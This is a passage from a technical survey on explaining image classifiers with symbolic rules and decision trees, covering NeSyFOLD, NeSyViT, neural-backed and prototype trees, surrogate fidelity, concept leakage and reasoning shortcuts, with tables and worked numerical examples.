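| Desert road, forest road, street | 3 | 96 | 90 | 92 (94) | 91 (92) |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 3 | 89 | 75 | 79 (83) | 78 (82) |
| Five kinds of room | 5 | 85 | 63 (65) | 64 (67) | 67 (70) |
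| Ten kinds of room | 10 | 70 | 36 (39) | 42 (46) | 44 (49) |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 98 | 73 (73) | 75 (75) | 85 (85) |

NeSyFOLD is more accurate than ERIC in every row, but the original network is far more accurate than either. Averaged over the seven rows, the network classifies 90% of the pictures correctly and NeSyFOLD classifies 75%. The gap grows from 5 percentage points with two kinds of room to 28 with ten. Padalkar and colleagues attribute this growth to the thresholds, since more classes need more filters and each filter's output loses information when it is converted to a bit.

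On the five sets for which ERIC's papers report fidelity, NeSyFOLD's mean is 73% and ERIC's is 70%. The paper's averages show a larger lead, 78% against 70%, because NeSyFOLD's average covers all seven sets. The 2023 workshop paper also included handwritten digits, on which ERIC was slightly more accurate (92% against 91%). The 2024 comparison does not include this set.

In the 2023 experiments with ten kinds of room, FOLD-SE-M found no usable rules in two of five runs, and accuracy averaged 20%. For the 2024 paper, the researchers learned the rules only from the 10% of each class's pictures that the network classified most confidently, so the rules reflect the clearest examples of each kind of room. This change raised accuracy to 42%.

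### Smaller rule sets

The size of a rule set is the total number of conditions in its rule bodies. Two methods reduce it further.

*Elite BackProp* is the sparse training method in the last column of the table. For each class, it strengthens the few filters most likely to respond to that class and penalises the others. Padalkar and colleagues trained each network with it for 50 more epochs (passes through the training images), using 5 filters per class for most image sets and 20 for the two largest.

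*Grouping* does not change the network. In *Using Logic Programming and Kernel-Grouping for Improving Interpretability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Padalkar and Gupta (2023) take the ten pictures that a filter responds to most strongly and compare its feature maps with those of every other filter. They use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps with the same pattern and 0 for two maps with no overlap. Filters with an average similarity above 0.8 join the group, and the group's response is the mean of their norms. Each filter starts its own group, so there are as many groups as filters and a filter can belong to several.

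| Size of rule set | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | Grouping | Sparse training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 52 | 28 | 11 | 12 |
| The same and kitchen | 118 | 49 | 31 | 16 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 127 | 26 | 18 | 7 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 176 | 60 | 53 | 23 |
| Five kinds of room | 171 | 131 | 83 | 30 |
| German traffic signs | 626 | 418 | 320 | 99 |

Grouping changed accuracy by at most about two points on these datasets. Sparse training usually gives the smallest rule sets, and on traffic signs it also raised average accuracy by ten points, though the five runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 13 points). But a developer who wants to know why a network already in use gave certain labels would get rules for a retrained network instead. Grouping is the better choice in that case, even though its rule sets are longer.

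In more recent work from the same group, *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) attribute the loss of accuracy to turning responses into bits only after training, when the network can no longer adapt. To try to avoid this loss, they train sparse filters for specific classes.

### Which model the rules explain

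The 2024 paper presents a justification as an explanation of the convolutional network's predictions. In the abstract of the *NeSyFOLD* preprint, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023) correctly attribute those predictions to the combined model of network and rules.

For the combined model, a justification that takes the order of the rules into account shows exactly how the label follows from the filters' bits.

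The rules are only a surrogate for the original network. With ten kinds of room, their label matches the network's for 46% of the pictures, so for most pictures they would justify a label that the network did not choose. Even when the labels match, the network's upper layers use the graded responses of all 512 filters, whereas the rules for the road scenes use ten bits. Software that uses such rules to explain the original network should at least run both models on the picture and withhold the explanation when their labels differ.

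VGG16 has twelve more convolutional layers below the one that NeSyFOLD reads, and the rules don't explain how those layers produce their output. If `trees2` responds to a green wall, the justification will still cite trees.

### Removing an unwanted concept

Readable rules can show that a network relies on the wrong concepts. A well-known example of this fault is a network that mistook a husky for a wolf because there was snow in the background. *A Neurosymbolic Framework for Bias Correction in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Padalkar, Ślusarz and colleagues, 2024) introduces NeSyBiCor, a method that uses NeSyFOLD's rules to find such concepts and then retrains the network to avoid them.

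In one experiment, a network distinguished desert roads from streets, and one of its rules used a filter named `sky1` to recognise desert roads. The researchers listed sky and buildings as unwanted concepts for this class and ground as a wanted one. The method then has four steps:

1. For each filter with "sky" in its name that counts towards "desert road", average its output over the ten training pictures that activate it most.
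2. Average the results across these filters to get a vector for sky, and do the same for the other concepts.
3. Retrain the network with an extra penalty for filter outputs that resemble unwanted concepts and a reward for those that resemble wanted ones.
4. Every few epochs, extract new rules and update the vectors, since the filters change during training.

The extra term in the loss is:

L = Σᵢ Σⱼ [ λ_B Σ_b cos(rᵢⱼ, r_b) − λ_G Σ_g cos(rᵢⱼ, r_g) ]

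Here rᵢⱼ is the output of filter *j* for picture *i*, r_b and r_g are the vectors for an unwanted and a wanted concept, and the two λ values set the strength of each part. Training minimises the sum of this term and the usual classification loss.

In the new rule set, `ground1_road1` was the only filter that counted in favour of "desert road", and no rule involved the sky. The researchers report that the correction reduced accuracy only slightly.

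They conclude that few or none of the filters still represent the unwanted concepts. The rule set is weak evidence for this because it contains only the filters that FOLD-SE-M selected, and each filter is named after the objects that fill most of the highlighted area. The network's upper layers still receive input from every filter, and `ground1_road1` may respond partly to the horizon. A more direct test would be to replace the sky in a set of pictures and count how many labels change.

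### Vision transformers

NeSyFOLD relies on filters that each detect a pattern in a small part of the picture. Many newer image classifiers are *vision transformers*, which have no such filters. They cut the picture into patches, turn each patch into a vector, and update each vector at every layer using information from all the others. An additional vector summarizes the whole picture, and the last layer normally computes the class from it.

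Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replace that last layer with a *sparse concept layer*. In their system, NeSyViT, this single layer takes the summary vector, and each of its neurons outputs a value between 0 and 1. After training, NeSyViT rounds these values to bits, and FOLD-SE-M learns rules from them as before. The names again come from pictures with marked objects.

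Three losses shape the new layer during training. The *supervised contrastive loss* makes the outputs for pictures of the same class similar and those for different classes dissimilar. For picture *i*, with P the other pictures of its class in the batch and A all other pictures in the batch, it is:

Lᵢ = −(1/|P|) Σ_{p∈P} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a∈A} exp(zᵢ·z_a/τ) ]

The vectors z are the normalised outputs of the layer, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. The *entropy loss* is the average of −[z log z + (1 − z) log(1 − z)] over all neurons and pictures. It is about 0.69 for an output of 0.5 and 0.06 for 0.99, so it pushes outputs towards 0 or 1, which reduces the information lost in rounding. The *sparsity loss* is the average size of the outputs, and it keeps most of them near 0. The entropy and sparsity losses would both be lowest if every neuron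 always output 0, but the classes would then look alike, which the contrastive loss prevents.

According to the abstract, NeSyViT is 5.14% more accurate than a standard vision transformer, while the introduction gives an average gain of 5.5%. NeSyFOLD, by contrast, lost accuracy on every set. Some of NeSyViT's gain may come from the new training losses rather than the rules.

The accuracy gain also means that the rules can't explain all of the standard transformer's decisions. If the gain is in percentage points, NeSyViT and the standard transformer must disagree on at least 5% of pictures on average, because two models that gave the same labels would have the same accuracy. Padalkar and Gupta stress that the rules determine the classification and are not added afterward, which is true for NeSyViT.

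Another drawback is that the contrastive loss rewards neurons that respond to all pictures of one class and to no others. A neuron could therefore become a detector for bathrooms as a whole and be named "toilet" because most of the pictures that activate it contain one. The rule "bathroom, because of the toilet" would then describe the bits accurately, but the network would have determined the class before the rules were applied.

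### Explanations by absence

Some of NeSyViT's rules identify a bathroom by the absence of kitchen objects. The sparsity loss may encourage this, since representing one of the classes with nearly all neurons inactive adds the least to that loss.

Under the 2023 road rules, if all ten filters are inactive, rules 1 and 2 fail and rule 3 applies, because `trees1` and `ab2` are both absent. A blank picture that activates none of the filters would therefore be classified as a "desert road", and its justification would list only things for which there is no evidence.

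Such an explanation correctly describes how the classifier tells its few classes apart. If every picture shows a kitchen, a bedroom or a bathroom, "no kitchen objects" explains well why a picture was not classified as a kitchen, but poorly why it was classified as a bathroom, because a garage or a beach would also lack kitchen objects. Users can make sense of the explanation only if they know which classes were possible, so it should name them: "Out of kitchen, bedroom and bathroom, the system chose bathroom because the filters for kitchen objects did not respond."

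Every filter or neuron has a value for every picture, so `not cabinet3` means that the measured response was below the threshold. The room may still have cabinets that are in shadow or of a kind that the filter doesn't respond to.

Some absences in a rule have no effect at all. The workshop paper's rule set for rooms has these two rules for bathrooms, in this order:

```
bathroom ← countertop1_toilet1_sink1
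bathroom ← not cabinet3, not countertop1_toilet1_sink1, bathtub1
```

A sentence based on the second rule would be "bathroom, because it has a bathtub but no cabinets and no countertop, toilet or sink". The last condition is there only because of the order of the rules. If the filter for countertop, toilet or sink had been active, the first rule would already have given the same label. A reader could therefore wrongly take the absence of a toilet as evidence for a bathroom. The method for removing unneeded conditions from branches would also work here, if it takes the whole list of rules into account.

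### Rules for every layer

NeSyFOLD and NeSyViT leave the computation below the chosen layer unexplained. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) extracts rules for each layer of a network. It first learns a small decision tree that predicts the class from the values in the last hidden layer. It then treats each condition in that tree as a new class to predict from the layer below, and repeats this down to the inputs.

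One example is a tiny network that outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The extracted program gives class 0 if the value of a certain node in the second hidden layer is at most −0.372. This holds if the value of a node in the first layer is at most 0.223 or above 0.746. That condition holds if both inputs are 0 or both are 1. A justification can therefore trace the output back to the inputs.

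The program is still a surrogate for the network, and the paper's fidelity measure doesn't show how often the two disagree. Trieu and Son divide the rules' accuracy by the network's. In their best result, on 1,000 artificial examples with ten features, the rules were 94% accurate and the network 96.3%, which gives a fidelity of nearly 98%. But if the two make their mistakes on different examples, they disagree on almost 10% of them. On a harder version of the task, the rules reached at most 83.4% accuracy and the network 91.9%.

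The program grows in proportion to the network, and Trieu and Son concede that it may be hard to read. Both of their experiments used artificial tables of numbers, and they leave convolutional networks and images to future work.

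## Decision trees built on an image network's features

NeSyFOLD's rules replace a network's upper layers and classify the pictures. A tree built on a network's features can do the same, or it can leave the classification to the network and only describe how the network arrived at it. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) built a tree of the second kind in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*.

### Reducing a network to weighted sums

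Zhang and colleagues first change the network so that its filters are easier to name. They modify its top convolutional layer, add another above it, and train the filters with a *filter loss*, which needs no labelled parts. This loss is low if a filter responds at a single spot when some part of the animal is visible and stays inactive otherwise. After training, they assign each filter to a part, such as the head or the tail, based on the region it responds to.

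The layers above these filters compute weighted sums and pass them through *ReLU* units, which replace negative values with 0. For any one picture, each unit either lets its input through or blocks it, so together the layers act like one large weighted sum:

y = Σ g(h,w,d) · x(h,w,d) + b

Here y is the network's score for the class, x(h,w,d) is the response of filter *d* at position (h,w), and the weight g(h,w,d) is the derivative of y with respect to that response. Another picture may open and block different units, which gives it different weights. Zhang and colleagues then combine the positions, so that each filter has one response and one weight:

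y ≈ gᵀx + b

A filter's weight multiplied by its response is its *contribution* to the score.

### Merging the sums into a tree

The tree starts with one leaf for every training picture of the class, and each leaf holds that picture's weights. The program then merges nodes two at a time. A merged node has a single set of weights, w = α ∘ ḡ, for all its pictures. The vector ḡ is the direction most similar to the pictures' own weights, and α is a list of 1s and 0s that keeps some filters and drops the rest. For a node with *n* pictures, the program chooses α and b to minimise:

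(1/n) Σᵢ (wᵀxᵢ + b − yᵢ)² + λ‖α‖₁

The first term measures how far the node's scores are from the network's, and the second penalizes every filter kept. The program picks each merger by how much it improves a criterion for the whole tree, relative to the number of pictures involved. The criterion rewards trees that separate the class from other pictures and have few nodes directly below the root.

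To explain a new picture, the software gets the picture's weights from the network and moves down the tree from the root, each time to the child with the most similar weights. The nodes on this branch contain no tests, so there are no unneeded conditions to remove. Each node is an explanation by itself, and the explanations become more specific further down the branch.

A part's contribution is the sum of its filters' contributions. Suppose the head adds 1.0 to the score for "bird", the feet add 0.3, and the tail subtracts 0.3. Zhang and colleagues report each part's share of the total absolute contribution, which here is 62.5% for the head and 18.75% each for the feet and the tail. The feet and the tail look equally important, although the tail counted against "bird". A sentence based on these shares should identify the parts that counted against the class.

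### How closely the tree follows the network

The experiments used four network designs and three image collections with marked animal parts. PASCAL-Part supplied six kinds of animal, and the ILSVRC Animal-Part collection supplied 30. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has about 11,800 photographs of 200 bird species, which the researchers merged into one class, "bird". Each network only had to tell one kind of animal from random pictures. The tree for CUB can therefore explain why a picture is classified as a bird, but not what distinguishes one species from another.

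To check the contributions, the researchers removed the responses of one part's filters and measured how much the network's score changed. On the bird pictures, the contributions given by the nodes just below the root differed from the measured changes by a mean of 1.3% of the average score across four parts. The error was largest for the breast, at 2.8%. An error of that size is small for a part that contributes half the score, but it is nearly as large as the whole contribution of a part that contributes 3%.

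They also compared the contributions of individual filters, scoring a perfect match as 1 and no overlap as 0. The table shows the range of scores across the three collections for VGG-16, the design that NeSyFOLD also used.

| VGG-16 | Just below the root | 100th level | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match of filter contributions | 0.21–0.23 | 0.37–0.67 | 1.00 |
| Error in the score | 0.052–0.075 | 0.034–0.083 | 0.00 |
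| Accuracy of the tree (%) | 91.5–94.4 | 88.7–89.4 | 85.3–88.2 |

The network was between 95.4% and 96.7% accurate. The leaves match it perfectly because each leaf holds the weights of a single picture. People would read the four or five nodes just below the root, but these match the network poorly, partly by design, since they omit minor filters to stay short. The other three designs had better matches at these nodes, between 0.33 and 0.47.

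The tree classifies worst at the leaves, where it copies the network's reasons exactly. Zhang and colleagues explain that they built the tree to find reasons shared by pictures of one class, and that it ignores all other pictures. Zhang and Zhu (2018) write in their survey, *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, that the tree "is not designed for classification". Zhang and colleagues also call the explanation approximate, because a filter may respond to the wrong thing in a difficult picture.

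*Deriving Equivalent Symbol-Based Decision Models from Feedforward Neural Networks* (2025) also started from single inputs. Its software finds the neurons that mattered for each classification, turns them into a decision path, and combines the paths into a tree.

### TreeICE and the Canada warbler

Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, object that the method of Zhang and colleagues requires retraining the network. Their own system, TreeICE, works with a network that someone has already trained. It takes the responses of the last convolutional layer and looks for patterns in them, using a method called *non-negative matrix factorisation*:

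A ≈ S · D

Each row of A contains all filter responses at one position in one picture. Each row of D describes a *concept*, which is a combination of filters that tend to respond together, and S gives the strength of each concept at each position. S and D contain no negative numbers, so concepts cannot cancel each other out. TreeICE then averages each concept's strength over the picture. CART, a standard learning program, builds a decision tree that uses these averages to predict the network's output class.

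Every node shows the five pictures with the highest scores for its concept and highlights the relevant regions. Mutahar and Miller print a tree with 15 concepts for four bird species. Its first node tests concept 9, which they describe as a yellow body. The bird in the test picture also has a yellow body, so the path follows the side marked "similar" and eventually reaches the leaf for the Canada warbler.

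The explanation "Canada warbler, because it has a yellow body" would leave out the later tests on the branch and the fact that the tree could output only four species.

"Similar" means that a score is above a threshold, and averaging makes that score ambiguous. On a grid of 49 positions, a concept with a strength of 0.2 at 40 positions gets the same average as one with 0.8 at 10 positions. A bird with a pale yellow wash could therefore pass the same test as one with a small, bright yellow patch.

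TreeICE's tree gave the same class as the network for 78.71% of pictures, averaged over different numbers of species and concepts. A linear model, which adds up weighted concept scores, reached 88.93%. But with only five concepts, the linear model's agreement with the network fell to 20% or less in some settings, while the tree's stayed above 50%. Mutahar and Miller accept the tree's lower average because the tree was easier for people to interpret in their experiments.

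### Neural-backed decision trees

*NBDT* (Wan, Dunlap and colleagues, 2020) replaces a network's last layer with a *neural-backed decision tree*, which makes the decision itself and so doesn't have to imitate another model. The last layer normally has one list of weights per class and computes a class's score by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. NBDT groups classes with similar weights, then groups the groups, until all classes are in one tree. The weights of an inner node are the average of the weights of all classes below it.

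At each node, the software computes a score for each child and turns the scores into probabilities. It can then simply go to the most probable child, which Wan and colleagues call hard inference. In soft inference, it multiplies the probabilities along every branch and picks the leaf with the highest product. The two can give different classes, as in this made-up example:

| Class | First step | Second step | Product |
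|---|---|---|---|
| cat | animal 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.286 |
| dog | animal 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.234 |
| ship | vehicle 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.456 |
| truck | vehicle 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 |

Hard inference goes to "animal" and ends at "cat", while soft inference selects "ship". The branch to "ship" goes through "vehicle", which had a lower probability than "animal" at the first node. In an ordinary tree the branch alone determines the class, but here "ship" wins only because the product of the probabilities along its branch is higher than the product for any other leaf. An explanation should therefore include the probabilities as well as the branch.

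The steps also contain less information than they seem to. Wan and colleagues point out that averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores, so the score for "animal" is the average of the network's scores for the animal classes. The path "animal, then mammal, then cat" narrows down the label without identifying any visible feature that made the picture look like a cat.

Node names come from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns by category. Each node gets the narrowest category that includes all the classes below it. Wan and colleagues treat such a name as a hypothesis and test it with pictures of classes that the network has not seen. In one network, the node that separates animals from vehicles sent 80% to 95% of these pictures to the correct side. But 88% of seashore pictures went to the vehicle side and mostly ended up at "ship", apparently because of the water.

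In 2020 the trees were about as accurate as the networks they came from (figures in per cent):

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 97.62 | 82.09 | 67.65 | 77.23 |
| Tree, soft inference | 97.55 | 82.97 | 67.72 | 76.60 |
| Tree, hard inference | 97.55 | 82.21 | 64.39 | – |

The first three columns are for one network design and the last is for another. These results depend on extra training with a loss that rewards correct branches. Without it, a tree on a smaller network was 61.93% accurate on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.92% for the network itself. The two must have disagreed on at least 14% of pictures, so a tree built without the extra training would poorly explain a network that a developer wants to leave unchanged.

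### Prototype trees

Prototype trees have visible parts at their nodes. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, call their version ProtoTree. A convolutional network divides the picture into a grid of 7 × 7 patches and describes each patch by a list of numbers. Each node of the tree has a *prototype*, which is a list of the same length. The software finds the patch closest to the prototype and turns the distance *d* between them into the probability that the prototype is present:

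p = exp(−d)

A distance of 0 gives a probability of 1, and a distance of 2 gives about 0.14. If the software has to choose between "present" and "absent", its answer changes from "present" to "absent" at a distance of about 0.69, where the probability is 0.5.

The network and the prototypes are trained together on class labels. After training, the researchers replace each prototype with the most similar patch from the training images and display that patch at the node. They also remove leaves that give every class nearly the same probability, along with nodes that lead only to such leaves. On CUB, this pruning removed about 60% of the prototypes, and accuracy stayed at 82.2%.

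One branch identifies a scarlet tanager by a red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye. The tree provides only the patches, and people supply words such as "red chest". Nauta and colleagues admit that it isn't always clear why the model rates a patch as similar to a prototype, or whether colour or shape was decisive.

During training, every picture goes down all branches at once, and the prediction is an average over the leaves, weighted by their probabilities. A single branch closely approximates this prediction. Using only the most probable leaf gave the same class for 99.9% of test pictures, and choosing the more probable side at each node did so for 98.7%. On CUB's 5,794 test pictures, the class would differ for about 6 and 75 pictures, respectively. If the developer uses one of these shortcuts as the classifier, the branch matches the classifier's prediction exactly. A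 branch has 8.3 tests on average and at most nine.

ProtoTree classified 82.2% of bird pictures correctly, compared with 79.2% for ProtoPNet, an earlier system that compares each picture with 2,000 prototypes and uses no tree. The best opaque network in the comparison reached 87.5%. Averaging five prototype trees raised accuracy to 87.2%, but a user would then have up to 45 prototypes to read. On pictures of cars, a single tree was 86.6% accurate and five trees were 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.8% for the best networks.

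The trees also show that the classifier sometimes identifies birds by what is around them, which a biologist would consider a poor reason. One node distinguishes gray catbirds from black terns by a green leaf, since the terns in the training pictures are usually surrounded by sky or water. Another branch identifies a white-breasted nuthatch partly by the sky behind it.

### Work since 2025

*What You See is (Usually) What You Get* (2025) extends prototype trees to genetic data. Each node has either an image prototype or a genetic one, and the system requests the more expensive genetic data only when a branch needs it. Some branches identify a specimen from the image alone.

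*Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) examines prototype networks without a tree, which usually justify a class by listing the prototypes with the strongest responses. The paper finds that the ten strongest are usually not enough to guarantee the class, and that pictures with wrong labels need much longer explanations. In a prototype tree that follows a single branch, the tests on that branch do guarantee the class, and the bird tree has at most nine tests per branch.

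*HCL-FF* (2026) puts the grouping method of Wan and colleagues to another use. It builds a class hierarchy from a classifier's weights and uses the hierarchy's broader categories to help train a network.

*MYOPIA* (2026) reverses the order of naming and learning. A large language model writes a decision tree from descriptions of the classes, and a person corrects it. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, then classifies each picture by following one branch. Nobody has to guess what the nodes mean because they are written in words, but the vision-language model may still misjudge a picture. In one test, the method produced a valid tree for 20 species, with 18 decision nodes and a depth of six. The researchers did not classify pictures with that tree and make no claim about its accuracy.

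### What 90% agreement leaves open

When the network still makes the decision, someone has to check whether the tree agrees with it. A surrogate tree with 90% fidelity disagrees with the network on 100 of 1,000 pictures, and for those pictures its branch explains a class that the network did not give. At TreeICE's average fidelity of 78.71%, this would happen for about 213 pictures.

The disagreements may also fall on the pictures that matter most. Suppose the network misclassifies 50 of the 1,000 pictures, and the surrogate gives the same wrong class for only ten of them. It can still reach 90% fidelity by agreeing with the network on 890 of the other 950. But a developer trying to understand the network's mistakes would have no branch that matches the network's answer for the other 40 misclassified pictures. Fidelity on the network's errors is therefore worth reporting separately.

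On the remaining 900 pictures the labels agree, but the reasons may still differ, as they did for the ducks on water. This small constructed case has 1,000 pictures of birds, which a network labels "tanager" or "other". The network goes only by the eye stripe and chooses "tanager" when there is none:

| Red chest | Black wing | Eye stripe | Pictures | Network's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | 400 | tanager |
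| yes | no | no | 50 | tanager |
| no | yes | no | 50 | tanager |
| yes | no | yes | 50 | other |
| no | yes | yes | 50 | other |
| no | no | yes | 400 | other |

Two researchers each fit a surrogate tree, but neither has a detector for the eye stripe. The first tree predicts "tanager" if the chest is red, and its prediction differs from the network's label on the third and fourth rows. The second predicts "tanager" if the wing is black, and its prediction differs on the second and fifth rows. Both trees have a fidelity of exactly 90%. No tree that uses only these two features can do better, because the network's labels are evenly split when only one feature is present.

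For the 400 pictures in the first row, both trees give the network's label. One explains the label by the red chest and the other by the black wing, but neither is the network's real reason. The trees' equal fidelity does not help choose between the two explanations or show that both are wrong.

Surrogates can also vary when the features stay the same. Mutahar and Miller report that CNN2DT, an earlier method for fitting trees to image networks, produced trees whose structure was unstable when the number of training examples changed.

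Zhang and colleagues' tree has an advantage here because its weights come from the network's own computation. If the network ignored the chest, a filter for the chest would get a weight of 0, no matter how often red chests and tanagers appeared together. Checking contributions by removing filter responses also tests reasons more directly than comparing labels does.

### Surrogates as a source of hypotheses

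Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, doubt that explanations added after training capture how a network processes its inputs, and see this as a reason to build interpretability into the network itself. Mutahar and Miller defend surrogate trees because, unlike a list of weights, the trees show which features seem important and how they interact.

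On this view, a surrogate is useful even if its reasons are unproven, because it helps a developer choose what to test. In the constructed case, the first tree suggests that the network relies on red chests. When the developer recolours the chests in some pictures and runs the network again, the labels stay the same, which rules out this explanation. The next test can change the wings or the area around the eye.

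Zhang and Zhu describe a test of a network that was supposed to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. Its score hardly changed when researchers covered the mouth or pasted in a different one. The network had based its score on other features, such as the eyes, that often appeared with lipstick in the training pictures.

This defence works for developers who can run such tests, but it does not help a user who receives only "tanager, because of its red chest" and cannot tell from it that the reason is untested.

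## Checking that named features match what the model detects

A justification or a branch can give a false reason even when every step is correct, because the reasoning starts from named features that a network supplied. If the displacement detector misses a displaced block, the program may correctly derive "stable, because every block is in place" from that false input.

### How detector errors add up

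The tower program uses four features. If each detector is right on 90% of images and the detectors err independently, all four are right on about 66% of images (0.9⁴). For the seven sign features, the figure is 48%, as calculated earlier. For all seven to be right on 90% of images, each detector would need to be about 98.5% accurate.

Detectors rarely fail independently, since a dark or blurred photograph can mislead several at once. If all seven sign detectors failed on the same images, the full list of features would be right on 90% of all images, but if no two failed together, it would be right on only 30%. A developer should therefore also count the test images on which every feature is right.

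Some detector errors do not affect the explanation. The stop-sign rule tests three features, and border colour is not one of them, so misreading it does no harm there. Other errors leave the class correct but make the explanation false, so class accuracy does not reveal them. For example, if a tower leans but the networks detect a displaced block instead, the label "unstable" is correct but its explanation is wrong.

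### Carrying probabilities into the explanation

Most image networks output a probability for each feature value, and the software passes on only the most probable value as a fact. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 for "no displaced block" therefore produce the same fact and the same sentence in the explanation.

The alternative is to keep the probabilities and apply the rules to every possible combination of features. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the general formula:

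p(y | x) = (1/Z) Σ_c [c and y satisfy the rules] · p(c | x)

Here x is the image, y is a class, and c is one combination of feature values. The square bracket is 1 if the rules allow c and y together and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the results for all classes add up to 1.

Their example is a car that must stop if its camera shows a red light or a pedestrian. The network gives the red light a probability of 0.9 and the pedestrian 0.2. If the two are independent, the combinations are:

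| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.08 | go |

The probability of "stop" is 0.92. Without the red light it would be only 0.20, and without the pedestrian it would be 0.90. An explanation could therefore read "stop (92%), mainly because of a probable red light (90%)".

The number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no feature, so software for larger programs has to compress the sum. NeurASP, a system from 2020, brings such probabilities into answer set programming. Many systems also save time by assuming that features are independent, which can distort the result. If a blurred traffic light is equally likely to be red or green, treating the two colours as independent gives a 25% chance that both are lit.

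Another method, fuzzy logic, assigns degrees of truth. *Logic of Hypotheses* (Bizzaro and Daniele, 2025) uses a version in which "and" takes the minimum of two values and "or" takes the maximum. Rounding the features before applying the rules then gives the same answer as rounding the result, so a yes-or-no explanation always matches the graded model's rounded result. Multiplying the values for "and" doesn't guarantee this match. Two features at 0.6 both round to "yes", but their product, 0.36, rounds to "no". However, taking the minimum doesn't account for doubt accumulating across features. Seven features at 0.9 still give 0.9, whereas multiplying them gives 0.48.

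All of these figures depend on the detectors' confidence, and Marconato and colleagues report that systems of this kind tend to be very confident even about features they have learned wrongly. A detector's probability can reflect uncertainty about whether a red light is present, but not about whether the output named `red_light` responds to red lights at all.

### One name for several things

A filter or neuron can respond to several unrelated patterns, so a name taken from its strongest responses may not fit the rest. In Wan and colleagues' neural-backed trees, for example, the node that separated animals from vehicles sent 88% of seashore pictures to "vehicle". The node sorted most other unfamiliar pictures correctly, so only a breakdown of the results by class showed that "vehicle or open water" would have been a more accurate name.

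Marconato and colleagues describe a measure of how much a system gives different things the same name. If the test images contain *m* different feature values and the system outputs only *p* of them, the *collapse* is 1 − p/m. A network that outputs only three names for images of four different digits has a collapse of 0.25. The measure doesn't detect swapped names, since a network that labels every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 has a collapse of 0.

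### Context and leakage

A detector with a sensible name can also identify the feature from its surroundings, as the lipstick network did by relying on other parts of the face. Such a detector may be very accurate on ordinary photographs, because the feature and its surroundings usually appear together.

*Concept leakage* is a related fault, in which a feature's value carries information about the class that its name does not include. Researchers have studied it mainly in *concept bottleneck models*, networks that compute scores for named features and predict the class from those scores. Suppose two species of gull have the same named features, but the score for "yellow bill" is about 0.93 for one species and 0.97 for the other. Both scores mean "yes", yet the layer that predicts the class can use the difference to tell the species apart. "Because of its yellow bill" would then be a poor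 explanation, since both species have one.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true features. If two equally common gulls share the same true features, that predictor is right half the time, so a model with 80% accuracy has a leakage of 30 percentage points. A model can leak information and still have a measured leakage of 0, because poor detectors can pull its accuracy below the predictor's.

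High feature accuracy does not rule out leakage either. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that raises its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in the feature "young". To measure leakage, the paper trains two simple classifiers on the same features, one with the true values and one with the model's predicted values. If the predicted values give better class predictions than the true ones, they must contain extra information.

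Some models use unnamed features as well as named ones to make predictions. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) tested models on BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes with 21 yes-or-no features and four possible actions. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found, on a scale from 0 to 100. A model trained on feature labels alone scored 60.3 on the named features and 64.8 on the actions. A model that also learned unnamed features scored 62.1 and 70.8. The two models detected the named features almost equally well, so the six-point gain on the actions probably came largely from the unnamed features, though the second model's trained output layer may also have helped. An explanation that lists only named features would omit the contribution of the unnamed ones.

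Rounding each feature to yes or no, as NeSyFOLD does, removes the information in the decimals but can lower accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead adds a training penalty that limits the information in each feature. When the researchers replaced predicted features with true values, one group at a time, accuracy rose with every group. Models with yes-or-no features started with far lower accuracy and improved slowly at first, but eventually reached high accuracy. Rounding also doesn't stop a detector from relying on context. A detector for webbed feet that responds to water will still output a confident, false "yes" for a hen beside a pond.

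### Right classes from wrongly assigned features

In a *reasoning shortcut*, a system learns to predict the right classes from wrongly assigned features. This can happen when the features are unlabelled and the network learns them only through the rules and the class labels. Riley and Sridharan trained each detector on labelled features, which avoids the problem. But if someone trained a tower system only on the labels "stable" and "unstable", with the rule "stable if it has two blocks and does not lean", the network could swap the two features and still classify every tower correctly, because the order of conditions in an "and" makes no difference.

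Marconato and colleagues give an example with handwritten digits. A network reads each digit and a rule adds the two readings. The only training examples are an image of 4 and 5 with the label 9, and an image of 3 and 2 with the label 5. The network could produce both labels by reading the digits correctly, but also by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

All the possible readings are easy to count. Ten pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the labels, and 59 of them are wrong. More information reduces the number:

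| Labels available in training | Assignments that fit |
|---|---|
| the two sums | 60 |
| sums, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| sums and products | 4 |
| sums, products, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |
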